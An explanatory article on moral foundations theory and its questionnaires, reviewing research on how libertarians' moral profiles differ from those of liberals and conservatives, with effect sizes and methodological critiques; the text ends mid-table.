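# The moral foundations of libertarians and technology workers, and what they would mean for AI systems

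## How is a moral profile measured?

The people who build AI systems may weigh moral concerns differently from the public, and if they do, the difference may show in how the systems behave. The usual instruments for measuring what a person counts as right and wrong come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement rests on a few separate intuitive concerns, which people and groups weigh differently. A person's scores on those concerns make up a moral profile. Libertarians, who want government to stay out of both private life and business, have an unusual profile, and engineers, software workers and technology founders may share it.

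### Five moral concerns

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) traces moral foundations theory to 2004, when Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed research in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology and proposed five candidate "foundations" on which cultures build their moralities. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies where psychologists have done most of their research.) The five extend an earlier scheme by the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who distinguished ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. His scheme has room for moral judgements that don't fit under harm or injustice. In India, for example, Shweder and his colleagues had found that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke rules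 about the pollution that death brings.

Proponents of the theory later set five tests for a foundation. People must commonly apply the concern when judging third parties' conduct. It must trigger a quick, automatic feeling. It must appear in many cultures, though not necessarily all. There must be evidence that people are born prepared to acquire it, and an evolutionary explanation for it must already exist. Proponents left the number of foundations open. In 2013 the theory's founders wrote, borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that there might be 74, 122, 27 or only five, but that there was more than one.

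The table below pairs each foundation with a violation from a set of test scenarios. Some of these scenarios appear in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study that adapted them for Poland.

| Foundation | Name in older papers | What it concerns | A violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to others | A woman remarks out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
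| Fairness | Fairness | Equal treatment, and reward in line with what people contribute | A boy jumps the queue because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Ingroup | Standing by one's own group against outsiders | An ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid his compatriots are |
| Authority | Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and to tradition | An employee tries to undermine all her boss's ideas in front of others |
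| Sanctity | Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | A morgue worker eats his pizza off a dead body |

The morgue worker hurts and cheats nobody, so a person who judged by care and fairness alone would struggle to explain what he did wrong. A reader who recoils anyway has had the kind of reaction the theory describes, one that comes before any argument.

Proponents often sort the five into two groups. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity hold groups together.

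Some psychologists reject the idea of separate foundations. Lawrence Kohlberg thought that all morality reduces to justice, and Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that it reduces to harm. On Gray's view, people presumably condemn the morgue worker because they sense that he has harmed someone, perhaps the dead person's family. The dispute is important for understanding how moral judgement works, but it matters less for comparing groups, since two groups can differ reliably in how much weight they give to respect for authority even if that concern is not a basic part of the mind.

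### The questionnaire

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ, by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek, has 32 short items in two halves. In the relevance half, respondents rate how much considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the agreement half, they rate moral statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

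Thirty of the statements count towards the scores, with six for each foundation, three from each half. The other two are used to detect people who are not paying attention. One is whether someone was good at math, and a respondent who rates that as extremely relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the statements.

Scoring is simple addition. Here are the care items, shortened, with the answers of an invented respondent named Anna.

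| Care item | Half | Anna's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | Relevance | Somewhat relevant | 3 |
| Someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person | Relevance | Very relevant | 4 |
| Someone was cruel | Relevance | Very relevant | 4 |
| Compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue | Agreement | Slightly disagree | 2 |
| Hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things one can do | Agreement | Moderately agree | 4 |
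| Killing a human being can never be right | Agreement | Moderately disagree | 1 |

Anna's total is 18 out of a possible 30. Many papers report the average per item instead, which for her is 18 ÷ 6 = 3.0 on the scale from 0 to 5. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, or about 3.4 per item, so Anna is a little below them. Moderates average 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity. Liberals tend to score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives generally show the opposite pattern.

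Suppose Anna disagrees with the last statement because she would allow killing in self-defence, and with the one about compassion because she puts honesty first. Both answers lower her care score, though neither means she is indifferent to suffering. Such quirks partly cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of people, unless a whole group shares them, for example because its members dislike absolute statements.

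MFQ scores correlate with other traits and behavior in the ways one would expect. According to Atari and colleagues, earlier validation work found that people with high care scores also scored high on empathy, generosity and pacifism, that those with high authority scores tended to respect tradition, and that those with high sanctity scores tended to attend religious services more often and to be more sensitive to disgust. But critics have found weaknesses in the MFQ, particularly outside Western countries.

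### The missing foundation

The MFQ has no liberty scale. The nearest item, on whether someone was denied his or her rights, counts towards fairness. Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, explain that the original theory did not include a measure of liberty. They were collecting answers through YourMorals.org, where volunteers fill in psychological questionnaires and see their own results. Libertarian visitors objected that their core value was not well represented. The complaint was fair, since libertarians turned out to rate liberty above every other moral concern.

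The researchers therefore wrote 11 new items in the style of the MFQ and gathered answers from 3,732 people. They then ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding which items people tend to answer alike. Nine of the items fell into two clear groups:

- Economic liberty, with six items, is the view that people may keep and use what they earn without interference by government. One item states that successful business people have "a right to enjoy their wealth as they see fit".
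- Lifestyle liberty, with three items, is the view that people should live as they choose so long as they leave others equally free. One item begins "Everyone should be free to do as they choose".

The correlation between economic and lifestyle liberty was only 0.27, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Someone's views on taxes and regulation therefore give little indication of their views on other people's private lives, and a single "liberty" score would hide the difference. The economic scale is also more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a scale's items, was 0.81 for economic liberty and 0.60 for lifestyle liberty, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

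Liberty remains a candidate for a sixth foundation. Atari and colleagues list it with honor, honesty, ownership and efficiency as concerns that researchers have proposed but not agreed on, and they note that there is not yet a measure of liberty that works across cultures.

One other instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, does include it. This is a set of 132 one-sentence scenarios, each describing a violation of one foundation or, for comparison, behaviour that is merely odd. The examples in the table of foundations above come from this set. Respondents imagine witnessing the act and rate how wrong it is, from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). This is closer to ordinary moral judgement than the MFQ, where people describe their own principles. Few studies need all the scenarios. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* used 21, three each for fairness, loyalty,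 authority, sanctity, liberty, physical harm and emotional harm.

The liberty vignette in that study describes a man who forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. Other liberty vignettes in the full set also involve people with power over someone else, such as parents, bosses and religious or social leaders. They are about domination in private life, and a socialist could condemn all of them as readily as a libertarian. A high liberty score on the vignettes is therefore poor evidence that a respondent values economic liberty, the part of the libertarian profile that liberals do not share.

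The choice of instrument limits what a study can show. If engineers take only the MFQ and score low on all five foundations, the result fits a libertarian profile, but it fits people with no strong feelings about liberty equally well.

### What the 2023 revision changed

The MFQ also has a problem with how it measures fairness. On one item, respondents rate whether they agree that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who firmly believes that people deserve what they earn and may leave it to anyone they like will disagree, and so score lower on fairness. Haidt (2012), in *The Largest Study Ever of Libertarian Psychology*, acknowledged that the fairness scores in the libertarian study mostly reflected equality rather than proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions.

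Atari and colleagues measure equality and proportionality separately in their revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2. An equality item reads "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income", and a proportionality item reads "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money". The MFQ-2 keeps care, loyalty, authority and sanctity, so it has 36 items, six for each of six foundations. It has no liberty scale either.

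They also dropped the relevance half, because its items made the scales less consistent and confused some researchers. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). They also removed the sanctity item about whether God would approve, because it partly measured whether the respondent was religious. Scores from the two questionnaires are not interchangeable, because the scales differ. A 3.0 is the midpoint of the MFQ-2 but half a point above the midpoint of the MFQ.

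The team started with 116 draft statements and cut them down in stages, testing them on 840 people in India and the United States, then 971 in India, the United States and Iran, and then 1,549 in the United States, Ecuador and China. The main study covered 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 200 in each. A final study of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, compared the new questionnaire with the old one.

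The results support separating equality from proportionality. The correlation between the two averaged 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A person can care about both, one or neither. Equality scores are higher on the political left, and proportionality scores are higher on the right. In the last study, the MFQ-2 accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in 30 other measures, including empathy, religiosity and political orientation, compared with 30% for the MFQ.

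A low fairness score on the MFQ could come from indifference to fairness or from a different idea of what is fair. Researchers can distinguish the two with the MFQ-2, and this is the revision's most useful contribution to studying libertarians and technology workers.

### Schwartz values and effect sizes

Some of the evidence comes from another tradition, based on the ten basic life values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. In the version that Iyer and colleagues used, people rate how far each of 58 statements serves as a guiding principle in their lives, on a nine-point scale from "opposed to my values" to "of supreme importance".

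These are goals in life more than judgements of right and wrong, and several of them, such as hedonism, are not especially moral. But they can distinguish concerns that the foundations combine. The MFQ's care items, for example, don't separate benevolence, which is concern for the people one often deals with, from universalism, which extends to everyone and to nature. A man who spends every Saturday helping a sick neighbour but gives no thought to a famine overseas would score high on benevolence and low on universalism.

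Self-direction, the Schwartz value nearest to liberty, means independent thought and action. It differs from liberty because a person may value thinking for herself and still favour high taxes and strict regulation.

Whatever the questionnaire, researchers need a way to say how far apart two groups are. The common measure is the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ typical spread of scores within the groups

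On the MFQ-2, Kenyans averaged 4.20 for care and Argentines 3.84, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.77 in both countries. Dividing the difference of 0.36 by the standard deviation gives a *d* of about 0.47, which is moderate by the usual rule of thumb that 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.47 puts roughly 68% of Kenyans above the average Argentine. Even at 0.8, about a fifth of the higher-scoring group falls below the other group's average, so a person's job or politics is an uncertain guide to their morals.

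Effect sizes matter more than statistical significance in this literature because many of the samples are huge. Iyer and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of respondents, nearly every difference is significant, even if it is too small to be important. They call a *d* from 0.10 to 0.39 slight, from 0.40 to 0.69 moderate and above 0.70 substantial, so their threshold for a large difference is a little lower than the usual one.

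## How do libertarians differ from liberals and conservatives?

For a long time, political psychologists compared only liberals and conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) found across four studies that liberals relied on care and fairness more than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. Libertarians fit this comparison badly because they tend to agree with conservatives about taxes and regulation and with liberals about sex and drugs. Most surveys ask people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, so libertarians are averaged in with whichever group their answer puts them in.

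In 2007 Ravi Iyer made a first comparison for the readers of a political blog, using data from YourMorals.org, where visitors could choose "libertarian" when they registered. Libertarians scored about the same as conservatives on care and fairness and about the same as liberals on loyalty and authority, as The Dish's *Libertarians In The Haidt Matrix* reported. The 2012 paper by Iyer and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger sample from the same website, and added liberty to the comparison.

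### The people in the sample

The paper covers 157,804 people who took part in at least one study on the site between June 2007 and January 2011 and had lived in the United States until at least age 14. Of these, 11,994 (7.6%) called themselves libertarian, 97,021 chose one of three liberal labels, 21,278 chose one of three conservative labels, and 17,541 called themselves moderate. The participants were volunteers and leaned well to the left, so their averages do not represent Americans in general.

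Few people answered everything. The site offered 30 to 40 questionnaires at a time and most visitors took one or two, so the numbers vary from scale to scale:

- 97,036 people completed the MFQ, including 8,539 libertarians, 64,109 liberals and 13,537 conservatives.
- 3,732 people answered the liberty items, including 525 libertarians, 2,181 liberals and 573 conservatives.

The liberty results come from 525 libertarians, about a sixteenth as many as the results for the five foundations. That is still enough to give a fairly precise average.

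People can mean different things by "libertarian", so the researchers checked what these visitors meant by it. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), libertarians placed themselves at 6.10 on economic issues, slightly to the right of conservatives (5.93) and far from liberals (2.83). On social issues they placed themselves at 2.49, much nearer to liberals (1.66) than to conservatives (5.16). Their views on particular policies were less liberal than their self-placement. 69% of libertarians favoured same-sex marriage, compared with 92% of liberals and 21% of conservatives, and 59% thought abortion should be generally available, compared with 84% of liberals and 18% of conservatives.

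The main findings also held when the researchers selected people who were liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, whatever they called themselves.

### The averages

All scores below are per-item averages on the 0-to-5 scale. A negative *d* means libertarians scored lower than the comparison group.

| Scale | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives | *d* against liberals | *d* against conservatives |
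|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 | −0.96 | 0.08 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 | 0.13 | −1.05 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 | 0.06 | −1.42 |
| Sanctity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 | −0.02 | −1.57 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Economic liberty | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 | 2.56 | 0.52 |

Libertarians score far lower than conservatives on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but about the same as liberals. Libertarians and liberals are practically identical on sanctity, and libertarians score slightly higher on loyalty. Low scores on these three foundations are therefore evidence that a group is not typically conservative, but they give no reason to call it libertarian rather than liberal.

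Libertarians differ from liberals on care and fairness. They score nearly a point lower on care. This is like answering every care item one step lower, such as calling cruelty "somewhat relevant" to right and wrong where a liberal calls it "very relevant". They score about two thirds of a point lower on fairness, though the MFQ's fairness items mostly concern equality, which many libertarians reject as a goal.

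Economic liberty has by far the largest difference in the table. The average liberal scores 2.32, close to "slightly disagree", and the average libertarian scores 4.27, a little above "moderately agree". The effect size of 2.56 is extremely large for psychology, where researchers often report effects of 0.2 or 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve, about one libertarian in eight scores above the average liberal on care, but only about one in 200 scores below the average liberal on economic liberty. The bell curve is a rough guide here because many libertarians score near the top of the economic liberty scale, but the two groups clearly overlap much less on economic liberty than on care.

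Lifestyle liberty also separates libertarians from liberals, but much less. Liberals average 3.89 on it, so they mostly agree that people should live as they like, though they reject economic liberty.

Libertarians score about the same as conservatives on fairness and 0.30 lower on care, a difference that Iyer and colleagues class as slight. Anna, the invented respondent who averaged 3.0 on care, would be almost exactly at the conservative average. People who describe libertarians as unusually cold are usually comparing them with liberals, who score much higher on care than either of the other groups.

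Part of the difference in care might come from sex, since 79.6% of the libertarians were men, compared with 50.6% of the liberals and 63.0% of the conservatives. The researchers therefore compared men with men and women with women. The effect size for care against liberals was −1.07 among men and −0.94 among women, so the mix of sexes explains only a small part of the difference. The effect size for economic liberty barely changed, at 2.65 among men and 2.40 among women.

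### Neither a midpoint nor a mild version of either side

Haidt rejects the common view that libertarians, who agree with each side about something, are somewhere in the middle of politics, and the average scores support him. Libertarians score below both liberals and conservatives on care and above both on both kinds of liberty. Their scores on the remaining scales are close to those of one side or the other. They average 2.73 on care, 2.16 on authority and 4.27 on economic liberty, while someone halfway between a liberal and a conservative would score about 3.4, 2.7 and 3.1.

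Libertarians score lower than politically moderate Americans on all five foundations, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points per item, based on the averages for moderates on the MFQ scoring sheet by Graham and colleagues.

Conservatives give the five moral foundations nearly equal weight, with scores all between 3.00 and 3.32. Libertarians, like liberals, put care and fairness well above the other three. Iyer and colleagues call this a two-foundation morality, which libertarians hold less strongly than liberals do. The researchers expect libertarians to respond less than liberals to moral appeals on behalf of people who say they have been victimized or oppressed.

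On the MFQ alone, libertarians look more like liberals than like conservatives. The absolute values of the five effect sizes add up to 2.3 against liberals and 4.5 against conservatives. Adding the two liberty scales raises the totals to 5.7 and 6.2, which makes libertarians almost equally far from both groups. These sums are only a rough guide because the scales overlap, but they show that leaving out liberty hides much of the difference, especially from liberals.

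Libertarians rate liberty above every other concern, as summaries of the study usually say, but liberals and conservatives also score highest on a liberty scale. Liberals average 3.89 on lifestyle liberty, just above their 3.76 on fairness. Conservatives score higher on both kinds of liberty than on any of the five foundations. Comparing averages across different scales is risky because people may simply find the liberty items easy to agree with. But wording alone can't explain why the gap between liberty and foundation scores varies so much between the groups. Libertarians' lower liberty score is 1.18 points above their highest foundation score, while conservatives' is only 0.19 points above theirs.

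### How the liberty items became two scales

The researchers wrote 11 items covering several forms of liberty, then used a principal component analysis of the answers to decide how many scales they needed. Each item contributed one unit of variation. The first component, or group of items, accounted for 3.40 units (31% of the total) and the second for 1.48 (13%). The third accounted for only 0.74, less than one item contributed, so the researchers used two scales.

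They then kept the items whose loading (correlation with a component) was above 0.60. Two of the 11 items did not load that high on either component, so they went into neither scale.

The economic liberty questions cover more than economics. Syed (2025) prints a nine-item version of the liberty questions in *Two Concepts of Illiberty*, a master's thesis on the moral values that go with different political orientations. One item is about whether owners should be allowed to develop their land as they choose if they don't endanger their neighbours, which is an economic question. Another reads "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives", and a third concerns keeping one's country out of treaties that limit its freedom to act. Iyer and colleagues themselves call the scale "economic/government liberty".

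Two items in Syed's version are reverse-scored. Respondents lose points for agreeing that the government should do more for the common good even if this limits individual choice, or that the country should give up some sovereignty to join treaties that benefit the world. A woman might value her freedom highly but accept a higher tax to pay for hospitals. Her answers to such items would lower her economic liberty score because she also values something else. People like her probably account for some of the liberals' low average.

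The boundary between the two scales is also slightly unclear. Syed assigns seven items to the economic scale and two to the lifestyle scale, while Iyer and colleagues assign six and three.

### Groups found from the scores alone

Iyer and colleagues ran a cluster analysis to test whether the libertarian profile is a natural pattern or just the average of a mixed group. Comparing labelled groups can't answer that question, so the analysis grouped people by the similarity of their scores, regardless of what they called themselves. It covered the 3,094 people who had completed both the MFQ and the liberty items.

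The clustering used Ward's method, which starts with each person as a separate group. At each step it merges the two groups whose combination adds least to the spread of scores within groups, until everyone is in one group. This produces a tree of mergers, and the researcher decides where to cut it, which sets the number of groups. Iyer and colleagues judged by eye that three groups was best, and they looked at the political labels only afterwards.

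| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2,003 | 737 | 354 |
| Care | 3.65 | 3.26 | 2.21 |
| Fairness | 3.67 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Loyalty | 2.09 | 3.15 | 1.70 |
| Authority | 2.01 | 3.35 | 1.56 |
| Sanctity | 1.32 | 3.15 | 0.65 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 3.95 | 3.41 | 4.67 |
| Economic liberty | 2.44 | 3.63 | 4.24 |
| Libertarian | 6.1% | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Conservative | 3.8% | 44.1% | 5.6% |
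| Liberal | 73.6% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The third group shows the libertarian profile more strongly than libertarians as a whole do, scoring 2.21 on care and 0.65 on sanctity. Libertarians made up 59.6% of this group, compared with about 14% of everyone in the analysis. This is good evidence that the profile is a real pattern in people's answers, not a result of the researchers sorting people by label.

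By these percentages, however, only about 211 of the roughly 419 libertarians in the analysis, or half, landed in the third group. The other half had moral scores more like those of other groups, with roughly 29% of all libertarians in the mostly liberal group and 21% in the group where conservatives were most numerous. For comparison, about 4% of liberals and 5% of conservatives landed in the third group.

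So a person with this profile is probably a libertarian, at least on a website where libertarians are fairly common, though a given libertarian may well not have it. Where libertarians are rarer, the profile is weaker evidence that someone is a libertarian, because a larger share of the people who have it will be liberals or others who answer the same way.

In a second analysis, the researchers looked for patterns among the scales instead of among the people. The 374 respondents, who had completed most of the questionnaires on values, included 72 libertarians and only 31 conservatives. The researchers found four components, which they named conservative values, other-oriented values, self-oriented values and liberty values. Lifestyle liberty and the Schwartz value of self-direction belonged mainly to the liberty component, while power and achievement belonged to the self-oriented one. Libertarians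 scored highest on liberty values but about the same as liberals on self-oriented values. If libertarians' talk of liberty were really about ambition or greed, they would presumably have scored higher on self-oriented values too.

Economic liberty fit less neatly. It loaded at 0.57 on the liberty component but at −0.62 on other-oriented values, so people who score high on economic liberty tend to score low on care, fairness, universalism and benevolence. In the table of averages, the gaps between libertarians and liberals on care, fairness and economic liberty are therefore, to some extent, measures of the same difference.

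### Are libertarians amoral?

On their own, the five MFQ scores might suggest that libertarians care less about morality altogether. Results from other questionnaires in the study seem to support this. One questionnaire, which 8,078 people completed, measures moral idealism, the view that concern for other people's welfare is at the heart of morality. It includes the statement that people should make sure they never intentionally harm anyone, even slightly. Libertarians scored below both liberals (*d* = −0.64) and conservatives (*d* = −0.21).

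In a smaller study, 606 people rated from 1 to 4 how important various good traits were to their sense of self. Some traits were moral, such as being kind or loyal, and others were useful or attractive, such as being hardworking or funny. Libertarians were the only group to rate the non-moral traits (3.04) above the moral ones (2.84), although only 77 of them took part.

Iyer and colleagues write, "If liberty is included as a moral value, libertarians are not amoral." They argue that moral psychologists had paid little attention to negative liberty, Isaiah Berlin's term for freedom from interference, and so had left out what libertarians treat as a moral matter. They add that libertarians may distrust the usual moral concerns because governments and majorities can use them to justify overriding individual rights.

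Reason's *Libertarians Do Too Have Morals*, written by a libertarian, claims that libertarian morality is better than its rivals. It credits that morality with the rule of law, free speech, religious tolerance and modern prosperity, and concedes that liberals and conservatives "may love people more". A questionnaire can't test such a broad historical claim, but the article shows that some libertarians accept the finding about care and don't regard it as a criticism.

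Libertarians can treat leaving people alone as a moral concern, not merely as a preference for being left alone themselves. Iyer and colleagues quote Ron Paul, a Republican congressman with libertarian views, arguing against a law banning online gambling. Paul doesn't dispute the view that gambling is immoral and financially foolish. He argues that people are responsible for their own lives, that their neighbours have no right to tell them how to live as long as they respect their neighbours' rights, and that the government therefore may not punish gamblers.

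Anyone who makes this argument takes on a duty. A libertarian who despises gambling has to leave gamblers alone and oppose a law against gambling that he might otherwise have welcomed. If he wanted freedom only for himself, he would have no reason to defend them. As with other moral rules, the duty applies to everyone, it can be hard to follow, and people can blame others for breaking it.

The same duty may help explain a result by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, which the paper cites. Libertarians were less outraged than liberals, conservatives or socialists by the idea of buying and selling body parts for transplants. If the seller and the buyer both agree, a libertarian may think the sale violates nobody's freedom. The paper instead suggests that libertarians may just feel less disgust and less empathy than other people.

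Libertarian philosophers have given the duty several foundations. In the essay collection *Arguments for Liberty*, Jason Kuznicki starts from Immanuel Kant's principle of respect for the separateness and dignity of each person, and argues that a government that respects people in this way would be libertarian. The essay *Against Moralized Freedom* defends private property because it helps people direct their own lives, and allows that this defense would need rethinking if property turned out to oppress workers. Some libertarians, then, support economic liberty as a means to something that liberals also value, and could in principle change their minds about it if the facts were different.

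Liberals reply that freedom from interference is not enough. A child whose parents can't pay for school can't do much with her life, even if no one interferes with her. Since the late nineteenth century the American left has held that liberty also requires education, health care and some financial security, and that the government should provide them. Berlin called this positive liberty. Libertarians have traditionally denied that one person's need creates a duty for another. Both sides can therefore sincerely claim to value liberty while disagreeing about whether anyone owes the child more than not interfering with her.

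The evidence that libertarians are not amoral is also weaker on economic liberty, where they are most unusual. Several of the economic liberty items, such as the one about treaties that limit a country's freedom to pursue its own interests, state no duty to anyone. People could score high on those items out of moral principle, a practical belief that governments are incompetent, or self-interest. A lifestyle liberty item does state a duty towards other people, since it says everyone should be free to do as they choose so long as they leave others equally free. But the lifestyle liberty scale separates libertarians from liberals only moderately well, and less well than the economic liberty scale does.

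Adding liberty to the list doesn't change the care scores either. The MFQ's care items are not about whether the government should do anything about suffering, so a libertarian could give them all the highest rating without compromising his politics. On average, libertarians rate them about one step lower than liberals do.

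## How well does the finding about libertarians hold up?

The averages for libertarians all come from volunteers on one website about morality, who may not be typical of libertarians in general. Libertarians who visit such a website probably think about politics more than most people do, and may hold the standard libertarian views more consistently. Liberals made up 61.5% of the volunteers, but this does little harm by itself, since having more liberals only makes the liberal average more precise.

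### The sample

Iyer and colleagues share this worry. Visitors to their site were more educated, more politically aware and more often white than Americans in general, and they think the site may have increased the differences between groups by making visitors think about politics. They also suspect that people who choose the libertarian label hold stronger libertarian views, while milder libertarians call themselves liberal or conservative.

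The researchers could partly test whether recruitment shaped the results, because browsers usually pass on which page a visitor came from. They compared people who arrived through search engines, the New York Times or Edge.org (a website of essays by scientists and other intellectuals) with people who typed in the address. Libertarians scored lower than liberals in all four groups, with effect sizes between −1.00 and −1.18 for care and between −0.79 and −0.99 for fairness. The difference between libertarians and conservatives on care varied more. It was −0.52 among people from search engines but only −0.15 among people from Edge.org. The test did not include the liberty scales, and all the participants were still volunteers.

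A random sample of Americans would be better. Other researchers have found the usual differences between liberals and conservatives in nationally representative samples, but those results don't show whether the finding about libertarians holds. Iyer and colleagues point out that such surveys rarely include more than 2,000 people, which would mean fewer than 200 libertarians if they are under a tenth of the population. But even 100 would be plenty for a difference as large as the one on care. With 100 libertarians and 500 liberals, researchers could measure an effect of −1.15 to within about 0.2. The more serious obstacles are that most large surveys don't offer "libertarian" as an answer and have room for only one or two questions on each topic.

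Some support comes from a study that sorted people by their moral scores. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a group, about 20% of the sample, that scored below average on all five foundations. This group, which the researchers named "Low Moralists", leaned right on economics but lacked the religious commitment and attachment to tradition of more typical conservatives. This is close to the libertarian pattern, although a person can have low scores and right-wing economic views without especially valuing liberty.

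Iyer and colleagues included only people raised in the United States, so they couldn't test whether the finding holds in other countries. They expect to find similar people elsewhere, for example among supporters of Germany's Free Democratic Party, which favours both lighter economic regulation and more personal freedom.

### Men and women

Libertarians in the sample resembled the other participants in age, education and ethnicity, but about four fifths of them were men. This high share of men explains little of their difference from liberals on care, and the table shows the same check for the other scales. Each figure compares libertarians with others of the same sex, and negative numbers mean libertarians scored lower.

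| Scale | Men, against liberals | Women, against liberals | Men, against conservatives | Women, against conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −1.07 | −0.94 | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Fairness | −0.95 | −0.87 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.10 | 0.16 | −1.07 | −1.03 |
| Authority | 0.04 | 0.11 | −1.44 | −1.35 |
| Sanctity | 0.02 | 0.06 | −1.51 | −1.61 |
| Lifestyle liberty | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
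| Economic liberty | 2.65 | 2.40 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

All the large differences remain when men and women are analyzed separately. Some other differences shrink or nearly vanish, which suggests that the check works. Libertarians reported slightly less disgust than liberals overall (*d* = −0.20), but there was almost no difference among men (−0.07) or among women (−0.03). Libertarians were also a little more willing than liberals to sacrifice one person to save several in six moral dilemmas, but that difference fell from 0.23 overall to 0.09 among men and 0.17 among women.

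### Items that sound like libertarian doctrine

Someone who calls himself a libertarian and then agrees that successful business people may enjoy their wealth as they see fit has given the researchers much the same information twice. The lifestyle liberty item about leaving others equally free is also very close to what Ron Paul wrote about online gambling. The researchers wrote these items after libertarians complained that their core value was missing, so it is unsurprising that libertarians scored highest on them.

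Measures without obvious political content are a better test:

- On the Schwartz value of self-direction, libertarians scored higher than liberals (*d* = 0.27) and conservatives (0.61).
- On a scale of reactance, the tendency to resent restrictions and unwanted advice, they also scored higher than liberals (0.43) and conservatives (0.65).
- They considered being independent more important to their sense of self than liberals (0.38) or conservatives (0.37) did, though only 77 libertarians answered.

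So libertarians seem to value independence more than other people, but by a small or moderate amount. Their differences from liberals on independence are much smaller than the effect of 2.56 for economic liberty, most of which is probably disagreement about government and property. Iyer and colleagues concede that even the reactance answers might partly express political beliefs.

Aaron Ross Powell, a libertarian writer, makes a different complaint in *How Unique is Libertarian Morality?*. YourMorals.org asks visitors for their political label before they see any moral questions, and Powell thinks this leads libertarians to answer every question as if it were about the state. He imagines a baby drowning in a shallow stream, whom a passer-by could save by ruining a pair of shoes. Powell guesses that many libertarians would say the passer-by has no duty to help, because they would take the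 question to be whether the state may force people to help each other. But he thinks most of them would rush into the water themselves, and any who didn't would be haunted for the rest of their lives.

Powell made up the drowning-baby question, and the objection applies to some of the real items better than others. It applies reasonably well to the fairness items. One is about the principle governments should follow when they make laws, and another is about rich children inheriting money, so a libertarian could easily read both as questions about what the state should do.

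The objection applies less well to care, because the care items don't mention the government or a duty to rescue anyone. The item on whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person is closer to Powell's case, since a respondent who thinks nobody owes help might call it irrelevant while admiring people who do help. Respondents might treat the item on emotional suffering the same way, because hurting someone's feelings violates no rights. But these two items could produce the whole gap of 0.95 between libertarians and liberals only if the groups differed by nearly three points on each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

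Libertarians also scored lower than liberals (*d* = −0.91) and conservatives (−0.44) on empathic concern, which is measured with questions such as whether people often have tender feelings for those less fortunate. A libertarian can answer yes to that question without supporting any role for government.

Powell may still be right about behaviour. In *Libertarianism, Culture, and Personal Predispositions*, Hepsø, Hernandez and colleagues analysed answers from 226 American students, who gave their political label only at the end of the survey. The students divided imaginary points between themselves and a stranger. Their agreement with libertarian views, measured on a 20-item scale, had almost no correlation with how often they chose the altruistic option (−0.03). The test was weak because only 16 of the students called themselves libertarian, a software error let people pick more than one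 option, and the order was random, so many students would have seen the political scale before the points task. A proper test of Powell's objection would ask half the participants for their label first and half last.

### Low scores on everything

Some people avoid high numbers on questionnaires, whatever the subject. If libertarians tend to do this, they will look less moral than they are.

In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt concluded that some people habitually rate nearly everything in the relevance half of the MFQ as highly relevant and others don't. The relevance items cover five different concerns, so the answers shouldn't all rise and fall together. But when he treated the 20 relevance items in an older version as a single scale, Cronbach's alpha was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the 20 agreement items. In a nationally representative American sample that was given a shorter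 version, the figures were 0.89 and 0.70.

A simple correction is to subtract each group's average across the five foundations. That average is 2.32 for libertarians, 2.61 for liberals and 3.10 for conservatives. The libertarian care score of 2.73 is therefore 0.41 above the libertarian average.

| Foundation | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.41 | +1.07 | −0.07 |
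| Fairness | +0.77 | +1.15 | −0.08 |
| Loyalty | −0.07 | −0.47 | +0.02 |
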